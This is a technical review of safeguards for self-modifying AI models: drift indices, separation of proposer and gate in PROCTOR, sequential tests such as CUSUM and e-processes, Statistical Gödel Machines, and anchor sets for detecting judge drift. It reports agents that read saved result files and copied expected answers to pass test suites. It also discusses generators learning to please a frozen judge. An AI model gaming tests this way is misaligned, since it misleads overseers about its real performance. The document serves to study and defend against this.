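Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every new version that a model makes of itself. Their evidence comes from one model family and mostly from mathematics. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an automated news article, dates the preprint to 16 November and reports no independent replication ten days later.

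### A composite drift index

The framework of Sahoo and colleagues, also called SAHOO, monitors several numbers and stops when any of them crosses a limit. The main one is the Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four differences between the model's current answer and its original one:

| Part | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning | 0.38 |
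| Distributional | How far the set of recent embeddings has moved from the original set | 0.29 |
| Structural | Changes in features such as length, line count and lists | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Difference in word frequencies | 0.12 |

The comparison is always with the first model, so many small changes can add up to an alarm. The method chooses the weights that best separate answers people have labelled as drifted from those labelled as not drifted. It then picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances missed drift against false alarms. Calibration used 54 observations, from 18 tasks with three cycles each, and gave a threshold of 0.44.

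The index contains no evaluator score, so it measures how much the answers have changed but not whether they are better or worse. Its semantic part is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0.5 for two embeddings at right angles, a typical value for unrelated texts. An answer with an unrelated meaning but no other measured difference would score only 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19, far below the threshold. A correction that also changes the wording and layout could easily score higher.

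Two other checks cover some of this gap. One calculates the share of explicit constraints that an answer satisfies, such as valid code or no invented facts. The other estimates the risk that quality will fall more than a margin δ below its previous best:

risk = Φ((best quality − δ − predicted quality) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of past quality, and the prediction comes from a straight line through past cycles. The method adds to the risk when that line slopes clearly downward. The reported risk threshold of 0.803 is lenient. If the best quality so far is 0.80, δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.04, the process stops only when the predicted quality falls below 0.716.

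The process also stops if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, if the constraint score is zero, or if it reaches a maximum number of cycles. The constraint condition is lenient, because a process can repeatedly violate some constraints without its score reaching zero.

Sahoo and colleagues ran the framework on 189 tasks. Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 on truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The programming and mathematics tasks had no constraint violations, but the truthfulness tasks had 170, 91 of them fabrications.

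These results provide little evidence about gating weight updates. The experiments produced each "improved model" by giving the model a new prompt, and the paper describes no weight training. The experiments also had no comparison run without the safeguards, so the gains could have occurred without them. The paper is also inconsistent about how many tasks converged within the cycle limit, giving 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another.

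### What must stay out of the model's reach

A gate whose only evidence is a judge's verdict inherits the judge's mistakes. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, argues that fixed rules should be able to overrule the judge, and that the judge should never be able to overrule them. His system, PROCTOR, rewrites prompts and leaves weights alone. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change, and a third, the Teacher, judges the draft. None of the three can apply it. A separate program holds the files and tools, and it follows this rule:

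apply the change only if the fixed checks pass and the Teacher approves

keep the change only if the measured pass rate is at least as high as before

The fixed checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces output in the required format. They run first because they use almost no compute. In one run that Wahi measured, diagnosing, drafting and judging the change took about 15,000 tokens, while testing the system took about 45 million.

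An early prototype shows why the format check matters. A proposed change replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without ratings, and the scoring program filled in a default rating of 3 everywhere. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's earlier scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection rule chose the broken prompt. The same fault could occur in weight training, so a gate should count an unreadable score as missing and treat a rise in missing scores as a reason to stop.

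Over about 50 iterations, PROCTOR's gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and received the Teacher's approval, but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a judge's approval of a proposed change does not predict its effect. It is weaker evidence for the fixed checks, because a new measurement caught those six. Two other rejections happened partly because the drafting model's instructions allowed more examples than the gate did.

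Wahi reports single runs on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so chance may explain some small differences in the pass rate. The rule for keeping a change has no margin of error and keeps changes that make no measurable difference.

Any of these rules can fail if agents have access to the test material. Wahi found that in early runs without proper isolation, agents opened saved result files and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contracts suite with that access, but only 68.1% without it. The copying was discovered when agents gave the expected answer to an impossible case, where that answer was a mistake no honest analysis would produce. PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose, and a pass on one triggers an investigation.

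For weight training, the generator must not be able to change the gate's code, its thresholds, the saved evaluator, the log or the checkpoints, or to read the test prompts or their answers. A model that only writes text during training has no direct way to do any of this, but an agent that can run code may be able to. Fan and colleagues' second version met part of this standard by sealing the model's workspace and reserving the test problems, but it left the final decision to the model.

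The developer can also break the separation by accident. If the drift statistic becomes part of the reward, training will push the generator towards answers that keep the statistic low, whether or not the drift has stopped. Detailed feedback after a rejection has a similar effect. PROCTOR gives the drafting model up to three attempts and the reasons for each rejection, and Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may only be better tailored to the Teacher.

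## Statistics for a gate that checks again and again

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. A gate may run the test after every batch for thousands of batches, and each check is another chance for noise to cause an alarm.

### How false alarms accumulate

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. They considered an analyst who repeats a 5% test on all the data so far as more arrive, when there is no real effect. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints their results for normally distributed data. The chance of at least one false positive is 19.4% after 10 tests, 24.8% after 20, 32.0% after 50 and 37.4% after 100. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives matching figures for a longer range, shown in the middle column below.

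| Number of 5% tests | Chance of a false alarm, same growing data | Chance of a false alarm, fresh data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |

The middle column rises slowly because each test reuses all the earlier data, so its result is usually close to the previous one. It still approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. The right-hand column applies to a gate that tests each new candidate on fresh prompts. Those tests are independent, so the chance of at least one false alarm in K tests is 1 − 0.95^K.

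A test on a rolling window falls between the two, because it keeps discarding old data. When Li reran a 5% test of this kind on a judge's scores at every new observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

The simplest remedy is a stricter significance level for each test. For independent tests, dividing 5% by the number of tests is enough. This is stricter than necessary when the tests use overlapping data (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017, *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*). Pocock calculated that the overall false-positive rate returns to 5% with a level of 1.58% per test for five looks at the data, 1.06% for ten and 0.75% for twenty. In his example of a lymphoma trial, the difference between treatments at the fifth and last look would have been significant in a single test at 5%, but was not significant at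 1.58%.

Pocock's method requires the analyst to fix the number of looks in advance. Training runs often don't have a fixed length, and a developer who extends a run after seeing its scores violates that requirement.

### Detecting a change partway through a run

Drift may begin after hundreds of normal batches, and a test on the average of all scores so far then mixes the drifted scores with many normal ones. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method by the statistician E. S. Page that avoids this. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

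C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + log [p1(x_n) / p0(x_n)])

Here x_n is the latest score, p0 is the probability distribution of scores before the change, and p1 is the distribution after it. A score more typical of drift adds to the total, and a score more typical of normal operation reduces it. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the average contribution is negative before the change and positive after it. The total therefore stays near zero until the change and then climbs. The gate raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

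Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the developer wants to detect a rise of s standard deviations. The logarithm then simplifies to s(z − s/2), where z is the score's distance from the old mean in standard deviations. Dividing by s gives the version most people use:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + z_n − k), with k = s/2

A second sum with −z in place of z detects a fall. Among charts with the same average time between false alarms, k = s/2 gives the fastest detection of a shift of size s, according to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026). A common default, k = 0.5, targets a shift of one standard deviation.

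In a loop like Wang's, with 64 scores per step, a developer could treat each step's mean score as one observation. If the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.3/√64 = 0.0375. According to SigmaXL, a statistical software vendor, a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5 detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10.4 observations on average, and gives a false alarm about once every 465 observations. The gate would therefore detect a rise of 0.0375 in the mean score after about 10 steps, but a run of 1,200 steps with no drift would still produce two or three false alarms on average. The intervals between false alarms are roughly exponentially distributed, so about 63% of them are shorter than the mean.

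Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For the log-likelihood version, setting h = log γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) shows. For large γ, the average delay in the worst case is approximately

delay = log γ / D

where D is the KL divergence of the new score distribution from the old one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive reading of the formula. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the false-alarm limit requires log γ units before an alarm. For normally distributed scores that shift by s standard deviations, D is s²/2, which gives these delays:

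| Shift in standard deviations | Average of 1,000 observations before a false alarm | Average of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 111 |
| 0.25 | 221 | 442 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, but halving the size of the drift quadruples it, so slow drift takes longest to detect. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM achieves the shortest worst-case delay possible for any method under the same conditions as γ grows, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews. Later work, cited in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ.

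These results assume that the developer knows both distributions. In a training run, the developer can estimate p0 from scores collected before training, but p1 depends on how the drift will happen. A chart designed for a one-standard-deviation shift still detects other shifts, but more slowly than a chart designed for them.

The Page–Hinkley test is a variant that needs no baseline in advance. It compares each score with the running mean of all scores so far, x̄_t. In the form that *NOMAD* (2025) gives, with different symbols:

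m(T) = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − c), summed over t from 1 to T

alarm when m(T) − (lowest value of m so far) > h

The tolerance c makes m shrink when the scores are stable, so small fluctuations do not accumulate. This version detects only rises, so a developer needs a mirror-image version to detect falls.

The running mean is convenient, but it gradually absorbs the change. Suppose the mean score is exactly 0.60 for 100 batches and then rises to 0.65, with c = 0.01 and h = 0.5. The test raises an alarm 14 batches later. If the same rise comes after only 10 batches, the running mean catches up so quickly that m climbs by at most 0.39 and never triggers the alarm. A developer who has trustworthy scores from before training should therefore use them as a fixed baseline. Some versions, such as the one in *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026), also multiply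 the old total by a forgetting factor below 1 at each step. This gives recent deviations more weight but lets evidence of slow drift fade.

### Evidence as a bet

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, so it will eventually raise one on a long enough run, whereas an e-process limits the probability of ever raising one. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this approach anytime-valid because the analyst may stop at any moment, even an unplanned one.

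The easiest way to understand an e-process is as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has drifted. Let g be a monitored quantity between 0 and 1, and let q0 be its average when there is no drift. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and updates it after each observation:

W(n) = W(n−1) × [1 + λ(g_n − q0)]

λ is the size of the bet. The gate must set it before receiving g_n, and it must lie between 0 and 1/q0 so that wealth cannot become negative. Wealth grows when g_n is above q0 and shrinks when it is below. To bet on a fall, a second process multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(q0 − g_n).

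If nothing has drifted, the average of g_n − q0 is zero whatever happened earlier. The multiplier then averages 1, and no choice of bets can make money on average. Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gate stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α, and let p be the probability that this happens. Average wealth can't exceed the starting value of 1. The cases that reach 1/α alone contribute at least p × (1/α) to that average, so p/α ≤ 1 and p ≤ α. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20.

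The evaluator's mean score is usually a bad choice for g, because a generator that learns should raise it. Li monitors the difference between the judge's score and a human label on the same item, rescaled as (difference + 1)/2. A value of 0.50 means the judge agrees with people on average, and 0.56 means it scores answers 0.12 too high on average.

In an idealised case where q0 is 0.50, g is steady at 0.56 and λ is 1, each observation multiplies wealth by 1.06. Wealth is 19.5 after 51 observations and 20.7 after 52, so the alarm comes at the 52nd.

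Real observations vary, and variation slows the growth of wealth because a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Gaining 10% and then losing 10% leaves 99% of the original wealth. The effect depends on how noisy g is:

- If g is 0.36 or 0.76 with equal probability, its average is still 0.56. With λ = 1, the alarm takes about 75 observations.
- If g is 1 with probability 0.56 and 0 otherwise, λ = 1 is too large a bet. Wealth tends to shrink, and the gate will probably miss the drift. The best fixed bet is λ = 0.24, and the alarm takes about 415 observations.

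The developer doesn't know the best value of λ in advance. Li's method estimates it from past observations as the mean of g − q0 divided by the mean of (g − q0)². In the second case above, these means are 0.06 and 0.25, so the estimate is 0.24. Another method splits the starting wealth among several values of λ and adds up the resulting wealth. Choosing the most profitable λ after seeing the results would invalidate the guarantee.

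Two recent simulations compare e-processes with repeated ordinary tests. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated trials of two equally good treatments, with 100 looks at the data. An unadjusted 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials, while e-processes did so in about 2%. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) tested a fair coin over 200 tosses. An ordinary test with five looks falsely rejected fairness 16.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for an e-process. The e-processes were conservative in both cases, with error rates below their 5% limit, partly because they spread bets over many possible effect sizes.

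A simple e-process has more difficulty detecting a late change. In the yes-or-no case with λ = 0.24, wealth falls by about 0.7% per observation while there is no drift. After 1,000 observations without drift, it will typically be below 0.001, and it must recover that loss before it can reach 20. This raises the detection delay from about 415 observations to about 1,420. CUSUM avoids the problem by not letting its total fall below zero, which is also why it eventually raises a false alarm. A developer can reduce the loss by using adaptive bets, which shrink towards zero while there is no drift, or by starting a new e-process at intervals and giving each one part of the total error allowance.

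The e-process doesn't require normally distributed or independent scores, but the expected value of each g_n must equal q0 given everything observed before it. Scoring eight answers to the same prompt one at a time violates this condition, because if the first few answers to a hard prompt score badly, the rest probably will too. The developer should average the eight scores and count them as one observation.

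### A gate that demands proof of improvement

The methods described so far raise an alarm on evidence of drift, so they suit a gate that allows updates by default. A gate that blocks updates by default needs a test of improvement for each candidate and a limit on the combined errors across all the tests.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own program only after formally proving that the change was useful. Such proofs are rarely available for neural networks, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test on a stated measure of performance. The current version, revised in 2026, details the guarantee and its limits.

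Let U be the average score of a model over a fixed distribution of test items. A false commitment is the adoption of a candidate whose U is no higher than the current model's, so it includes candidates that make no difference. The theorem has two conditions:

1. Before the kth test begins, the gate sets an error level α(k). If the candidate is not an improvement, the test must have at most an α(k) chance of accepting it, given everything that has happened so far.
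2. The levels add up to no more than δ, the error budget for the whole run.

Then the probability of ever making a false commitment is at most δ. The proof adds the error probabilities of the individual tests, which doesn't require the tests to be independent. The candidates can depend on all earlier results, which matters because each accepted update changes what the model proposes next.

If the run has no fixed length, the gate can use this schedule:

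α(k) = δ / [k(k+1)]

Each term equals δ/k − δ/(k+1), so successive terms partly cancel when added, and the total never exceeds δ. With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Each test uses up its share of the budget whether it succeeds or fails. If the training program crashes and restarts, it must continue from the old test number, because resetting to the first test would use the same budget twice.

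The guarantee also depends on a protected verification layer, which contains the evaluator, access to the test data, the test code and the budget record. A candidate may change the model or its training procedure but not this layer. Changing the evaluator requires a new argument that the tests are valid, and a certificate issued under the old evaluator doesn't authorise the change.

If the developer keeps the same U throughout and adopts the exact model that passed the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ, U never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that U rises, because a gate that rejects every update also satisfies it.

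### What the error budget costs

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a numerical problem where they knew the exact value of every choice. A program had to approximate 36 integrals using one of seven levels of detail. At each of 40 rounds, it proposed moving to another level, and U was the share of integrals that it solved within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 trials of four rules. With a tolerance of 0.001, the results were:

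| Rule | Trials with a false commitment | Final success rate | Paired scores per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after a quick screen on 8 items | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screen, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Confirming each candidate greatly reduced the number of false commitments and had a smaller effect on the final result, but it needed more than eight times as many scores. The shared budget itself brought no visible benefit over separate 5% tests. With a tolerance of 0.0001, even the quick screen made no false commitments, and all three active rules finished at 60.96%, so the extra scores did not improve the outcome.

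A second set of simulations, with a mix of good, useless and harmful candidates, did separate the two kinds of test. The error budget reduced the share of trials with a false commitment from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from trials whose only errors were useless updates, and both rules almost never accepted harmful ones. The stricter rule also accepted fewer good updates. When the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 improvements per trial, compared with 1.30 for separate 5% tests.

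Part of this loss came from the e-process's fixed bet of 0.2, which was too large, as in the yes-or-no case above. With this bet and the simulation's noisy observations, wealth grows on average only if the gain is above about 0.1007, so a gain of 0.10 falls just short. At the tenth test, the e-process had a 4.6% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10, and even the best possible test on the same 512 observations would have had only a 14.6% chance.

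A formula in the paper gives a number of paired scores that is enough to accept a real improvement. Suppose the true gain is μ and the developer wants to accept it with probability 1 − β. If each paired difference lies between −1 and 1, and the developer tests once at a fixed sample size, it is enough to have

n > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α(k)) + √log(1/β))²

With δ = 0.05 and an 80% chance of acceptance, this gives:

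| True gain | First test | Tenth test | Hundredth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50,900 | 81,700 | 113,500 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 3,300 | 4,500 |

The number of earlier tests has a modest effect on how many scores are needed, because the error level enters through a logarithm. The size of the gain matters far more. A loop that produces 64 scores per step would take almost 800 steps to collect 50,900 scores, and a paired test needs answers from both models.

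These numbers are sufficient, but a less conservative test may need fewer, because the formula assumes nothing about how much the differences vary within their range. If their standard deviation is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, a normal approximation gives about 4,900 pairs for a gain of 0.02 at the first test. The developer then relies on that approximation, which becomes less reliable at very small error levels.

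Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a finite error budget can accept only finitely many updates if the evidence per test is bounded in a certain technical sense. For 512 observations per test, their bound on the average number of accepted updates is 2^512 × δ, which is far too large to predict when a real run would stall.

### A test on real weight updates

The revised paper also applies the gate to small-scale weight training. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After 90 epochs (passes through the training data), they copied the weights and trained three branches for 20 more epochs at different learning rates. They selected the best branch on one set of images, then compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from another set. The model they kept became the starting point for a second round.

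| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection images, in points | 11.69 | 0.43 |
| Gain on the confirmation images, in points | 11.95 | −0.02 |
| Draws where only the candidate was right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Draws where only the current model was right | 954 | 405 |
| Error level | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Decision | Adopt | Keep the current model |

The test uses only images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If the candidate is no better, each of these images has at most a 50% chance of favouring it. A split of 3,941 to 954 would then be practically impossible, while 401 to 405 could easily arise by chance.

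On 12,804 images that played no part in the decisions, the first update raised accuracy from 65.36% to 77.35%. The rejected candidate scored 77.39%, so rejecting it gave up only 0.04 percentage points. Each confirmation took about 32 seconds, compared with four hours for all the training. Such checks take much longer for a language model that has to write long answers.

The procedure worked with real checkpoints in this run, but two decisions are too few to estimate its error rate over many checks. Separate 5% tests would have led to the same two decisions. The confirmation draws came from a fixed pool of 49,968 images, and the guarantee covers only accuracy on that pool, so a long-running gate still needs fresh items.

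Wu and colleagues also re-examined longer runs that they had reported earlier. In one run with 40 proposals, the program adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. The revised paper treats this run as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the changes passed a valid test. It treats several other reported gains the same way.

### Small losses that add up

Strict improvement is a demanding standard, so a developer may prefer to accept any candidate that is not noticeably worse. The same problem arises with medical software that is repeatedly updated. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied approval rules for such updates in 2021 and examined what they called bio-creep. Wu and colleagues, describing that study, explain bio-creep as the deterioration that a series of "no worse than before" approvals can produce.

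The compromise rule from the previous section adopts a candidate if the data rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Suppose every candidate's true accuracy is 1 point lower than that of the model it would replace, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule adopts such a candidate 26% of the time with 2,500 prompts, 64% of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 50,000. More data makes the decline faster because it becomes easier to show that each loss is within the allowed margin. After 20 adoptions, accuracy has fallen by 20 points, even though each loss was within that margin.

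The error budget does not prevent these losses from adding up, because it only limits wrong decisions, and each of these updates was correctly accepted. The developer can require strict improvement, as Statistical Gödel Machines do, or compare each candidate with a fixed reference model as well as with the current one. Allowing a candidate to score at most 2 points below the reference limits the total loss. The developer still needs the comparison with the current model to avoid the baseline problem in Fan and colleagues' check.

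Feng and colleagues also considered rules that limit the probability of ever approving a bad update. They found that such a gate gradually loses its ability to approve good updates as it uses up its error allowance. The sample sizes above reflect the same tradeoff.

### Certificates for changes around a frozen model

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the same ideas for agents that modify themselves. The language model stays frozen. The agent can change only the software and instructions around the model, such as prompts, tools and memory, and how likely it is to choose each of a set of short strategy instructions.

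Each proposed change goes through a gate that remains valid under continuous checking. The gate can accept or reject a change, hold it for more evidence, or report that it found no solution. It issues a certificate that records the decision, the error budget spent and the relevant measurements. A separate e-value gate checks for drift in any reward model that the agent learns. For changes to the surrounding software, Sengupta adapts the gate of Statistical Gödel Machines and adds a correction, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes the data on which the gate will judge it.

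The theorems behind the certificates assume that the data, the evaluator and the set of possible changes do not depend on the system under test, but a self-modifying agent may produce all three. Sengupta treats whether the guarantees still hold in this setting as an open conjecture. They could still hold even when the theorems' assumptions are violated. Earlier work on predictions that influence their own outcomes proves that repeated retraining can still converge if each change has a small enough effect on the data.

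The experiments also leave the question open. The full system raised the number of programming tasks solved, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with one base model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs. Sengupta left out the gate on software changes because it took too long, so the gains are no evidence that this gate works. None of the reported runs changed any weights.

### The scoring rule has to stay fixed

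All these methods assume that the same score means the same thing throughout the run. CUSUM compares new scores with a distribution from before the change. The e-process needs q0 to remain the correct average when there is no drift. Statistical Gödel Machines guarantee that U will not fall, but only if U stays the same.

A frozen evaluator satisfies this assumption, but the test then certifies only that the score rose. In Wang's experiment with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell. By the formula above, about 180 paired verdicts would give an 80% chance of certifying that rise at the first test. The certificate would be statistically correct even though the generator had become worse at mathematics. An error budget does not prevent this, because it limits only mistakes due to chance and the judge's mistakes were systematic.

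A change of evaluator can also cause false alarms or missed ones. Suppose an e-process monitors the average score of a generator that is no longer training, and a new evaluator scores every answer 0.06 higher. In the idealised case, the gate raises a false alarm after 52 observations. A stricter evaluator can instead cancel a real rise in the score and prevent the alarm. Setting a new q0 after each change of evaluator corrects for the shift, but the developer has to know that the evaluator changed and needs trusted answers on which to measure the new baseline.

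## Fixed labelled items as a check on the evaluator

An anchor set is a fixed collection of answers with trusted labels, usually from people. The developer keeps it out of training and has the evaluator rescore it at intervals. Training the generator cannot change these scores because the answers stay the same. If the scores move by more than the evaluator's ordinary noise, the evaluator has changed.

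The human labels are not needed to detect a change. Let h_i be the label of anchor i, and let E_0 and E_1 be the old and new evaluators. The change in the average gap between evaluator and label is

(1/n) Σ [E_1(i) − h_i] − (1/n) Σ [E_0(i) − h_i] = (1/n) Σ [E_1(i) − E_0(i)]

The labels cancel out when two evaluators are compared on the same anchors, so a developer with saved scores could measure the shift without them. The developer does need the labels to decide which evaluator to trust. Suppose 120 of 200 anchors are correct answers, the old evaluator accepts 150 and the new one accepts 130. Acceptance has fallen by 10 percentage points, but the judge–truth gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.05, so the stricter evaluator may well be the better one.

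### How testing agencies check their scorers

Schools and testing agencies had this problem long before language models. If this year's essays score higher than those of four years ago, the pupils may write better or the scorers may have become more lenient. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, uses a procedure called trend scoring. NAEP shows current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. Scorers in 2020 rescored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, as NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* records. (NCES is the National Center for Education Statistics, which publishes the programme's technical documentation.)

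Agreement between scores from different years should be about as high as agreement between scorers was in the earlier year. It need not be perfect, because two scorers in the same year also disagree. According to NCES, agreement should approach 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question, but 60% is acceptable on a complex six-point writing task.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, note that the same issues arise when an agency replaces human scorers with a scoring program, or one version of a program with another. They also describe an error that anyone who builds an anchor set could make. Agencies often pick old papers by their original scores, for instance an equal number at each score. In an extreme example, the new scorers give each paper a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, whatever it got the first time. The conclusion then depends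 entirely on which papers the agency picked:

| Original scores of the chosen papers | Original average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | Scorers are stricter |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | Scorers are more lenient |

The new scorers behave identically in all three rows. A high original score is partly luck, which a second scoring does not repeat. The agency can correct for this by comparing the new scores with a second set of scores from the original occasion. For all papers that first received a 2, it compares the scores a second scorer gave at the time with the scores today's scorers give. It then does the same for every other original score and combines the results. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, only this conditional comparison was effective, not the ordinary paired comparison.

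If a developer fills an anchor set with answers that the old evaluator rated highly, any noisy replacement will look stricter, because some of those high ratings were luck. Choosing anchors at random or by their human labels avoids this bias. A second pass by the old evaluator also helps, because it shows how much the ratings vary without a change of version. Zhang and Yang found that changing a judge's version altered its top 30% of proposals more than running the same version twice did, by 11.9 percentage points for Qwen, 34.8 for Gemma and 13.8 for Mistral. But the old Mistral judge's two passes agreed so poorly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.34, that much of its reordering was noise. No anchor set can precisely measure how such an evaluator ranks individual answers.

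### Two processes and a guard window

Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026) uses anchors for continuous monitoring with a formal guarantee. In its setting, a cheap judge scores every response from a product already in use, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the team gets an alert when quality appears to fall. If the supplier changes the stronger judge without notice, the team cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter.

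Li runs two sets of e-processes, the betting measures of evidence described in the previous section. The main process tracks the product's scores and raises an alarm only when they fall. The anchor process draws a random item from the anchor set at regular intervals, has the current judge rescore it, and bets that the average gap between judge and human scores has moved from its starting value. It places a separate bet on each direction of change for each scoring criterion. With five criteria, the ten bets share a 10% error allowance, so one of them must multiply its starting wealth by 100 to raise an alarm.

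The alarms lead to one of three verdicts. Let W be the guard window, a waiting period measured in scored items:

- None: neither process has raised an alarm.
- Judge: the anchor process raises an alarm before the main one, or no more than W items after it.
- System: the main process raises an alarm, and the anchor process stays silent for the next W items.

"System" here means the product, which corresponds to the generator in a training loop. If both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because a product score from a judge that has just changed is unreliable.

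A decline in the product cannot affect the anchors, so the chance of wrongly blaming the judge stays at or below 10% however long the monitor runs. The opposite error has no such limit. A stricter judge lowers the product's scores as well as the anchor scores, and both processes start to accumulate evidence. Li calls this a race:

P(verdict is "system" when the judge has changed) = P(T_main + W < T_anchor)

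T_main and T_anchor are the times of the main and anchor alarms. The anchor alarm has to come before the main alarm, or at most W items after it. In one HelpSteer2 run, the judge became stricter at item 300. The anchor alarm came at item 735 and the main alarm at item 1,098, so the verdict was correct.

A more sensitive main process is more likely to attribute a change in the judge to the product before the anchor checks detect it. With a guard window of 50, Li increased the share of responses that the strong judge scored from a small fraction to 30%. The share of changed-judge runs that ended with the product blamed rose from 3% to 33%, although the anchors had not changed. A team that makes its product monitoring more sensitive therefore has to check anchors more often too.

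### What Li's experiments found

The experiments used two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains responses from AI assistants, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts. Li took 1,498 items from each and built streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. Li ran each condition 60 times with different random seeds. Two changes to the strong judge were real, and both were described earlier. One was the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, which mostly scored more leniently, and the other was the instruction to grade more strictly. In a third, artificial change, Li subtracted 0.25 from the scores and added noise.

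The switch of version moved the average on each criterion by 0.072 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting it depended on how much anchor evidence the monitor collected:

| Anchors | How often the judge rescored one | Anchor checks after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 45 | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | Every 8 items | About 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
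| 200 | Every 5 items | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The table does not show that 50 anchors are too few in themselves, because the smaller set also had only a quarter as many checks. With 200 anchors, the median delay was 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or roughly 100 to 110 anchor checks. A separate comparison in the same paper lists 97% detection for HelpSteer2 instead of 100%, probably because it excludes two runs in which the alarm came before the change.

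None of these runs blamed the product, but that was partly guaranteed. The main process reacts only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. The strict instruction was a harder test, because it lowered most scores and could set off both alarms. Li ran it with the judge changing alone and with the product declining too, 60 runs each, and counted how often the verdict wrongly blamed the product:

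| Guard window | Wrong verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Wrong verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

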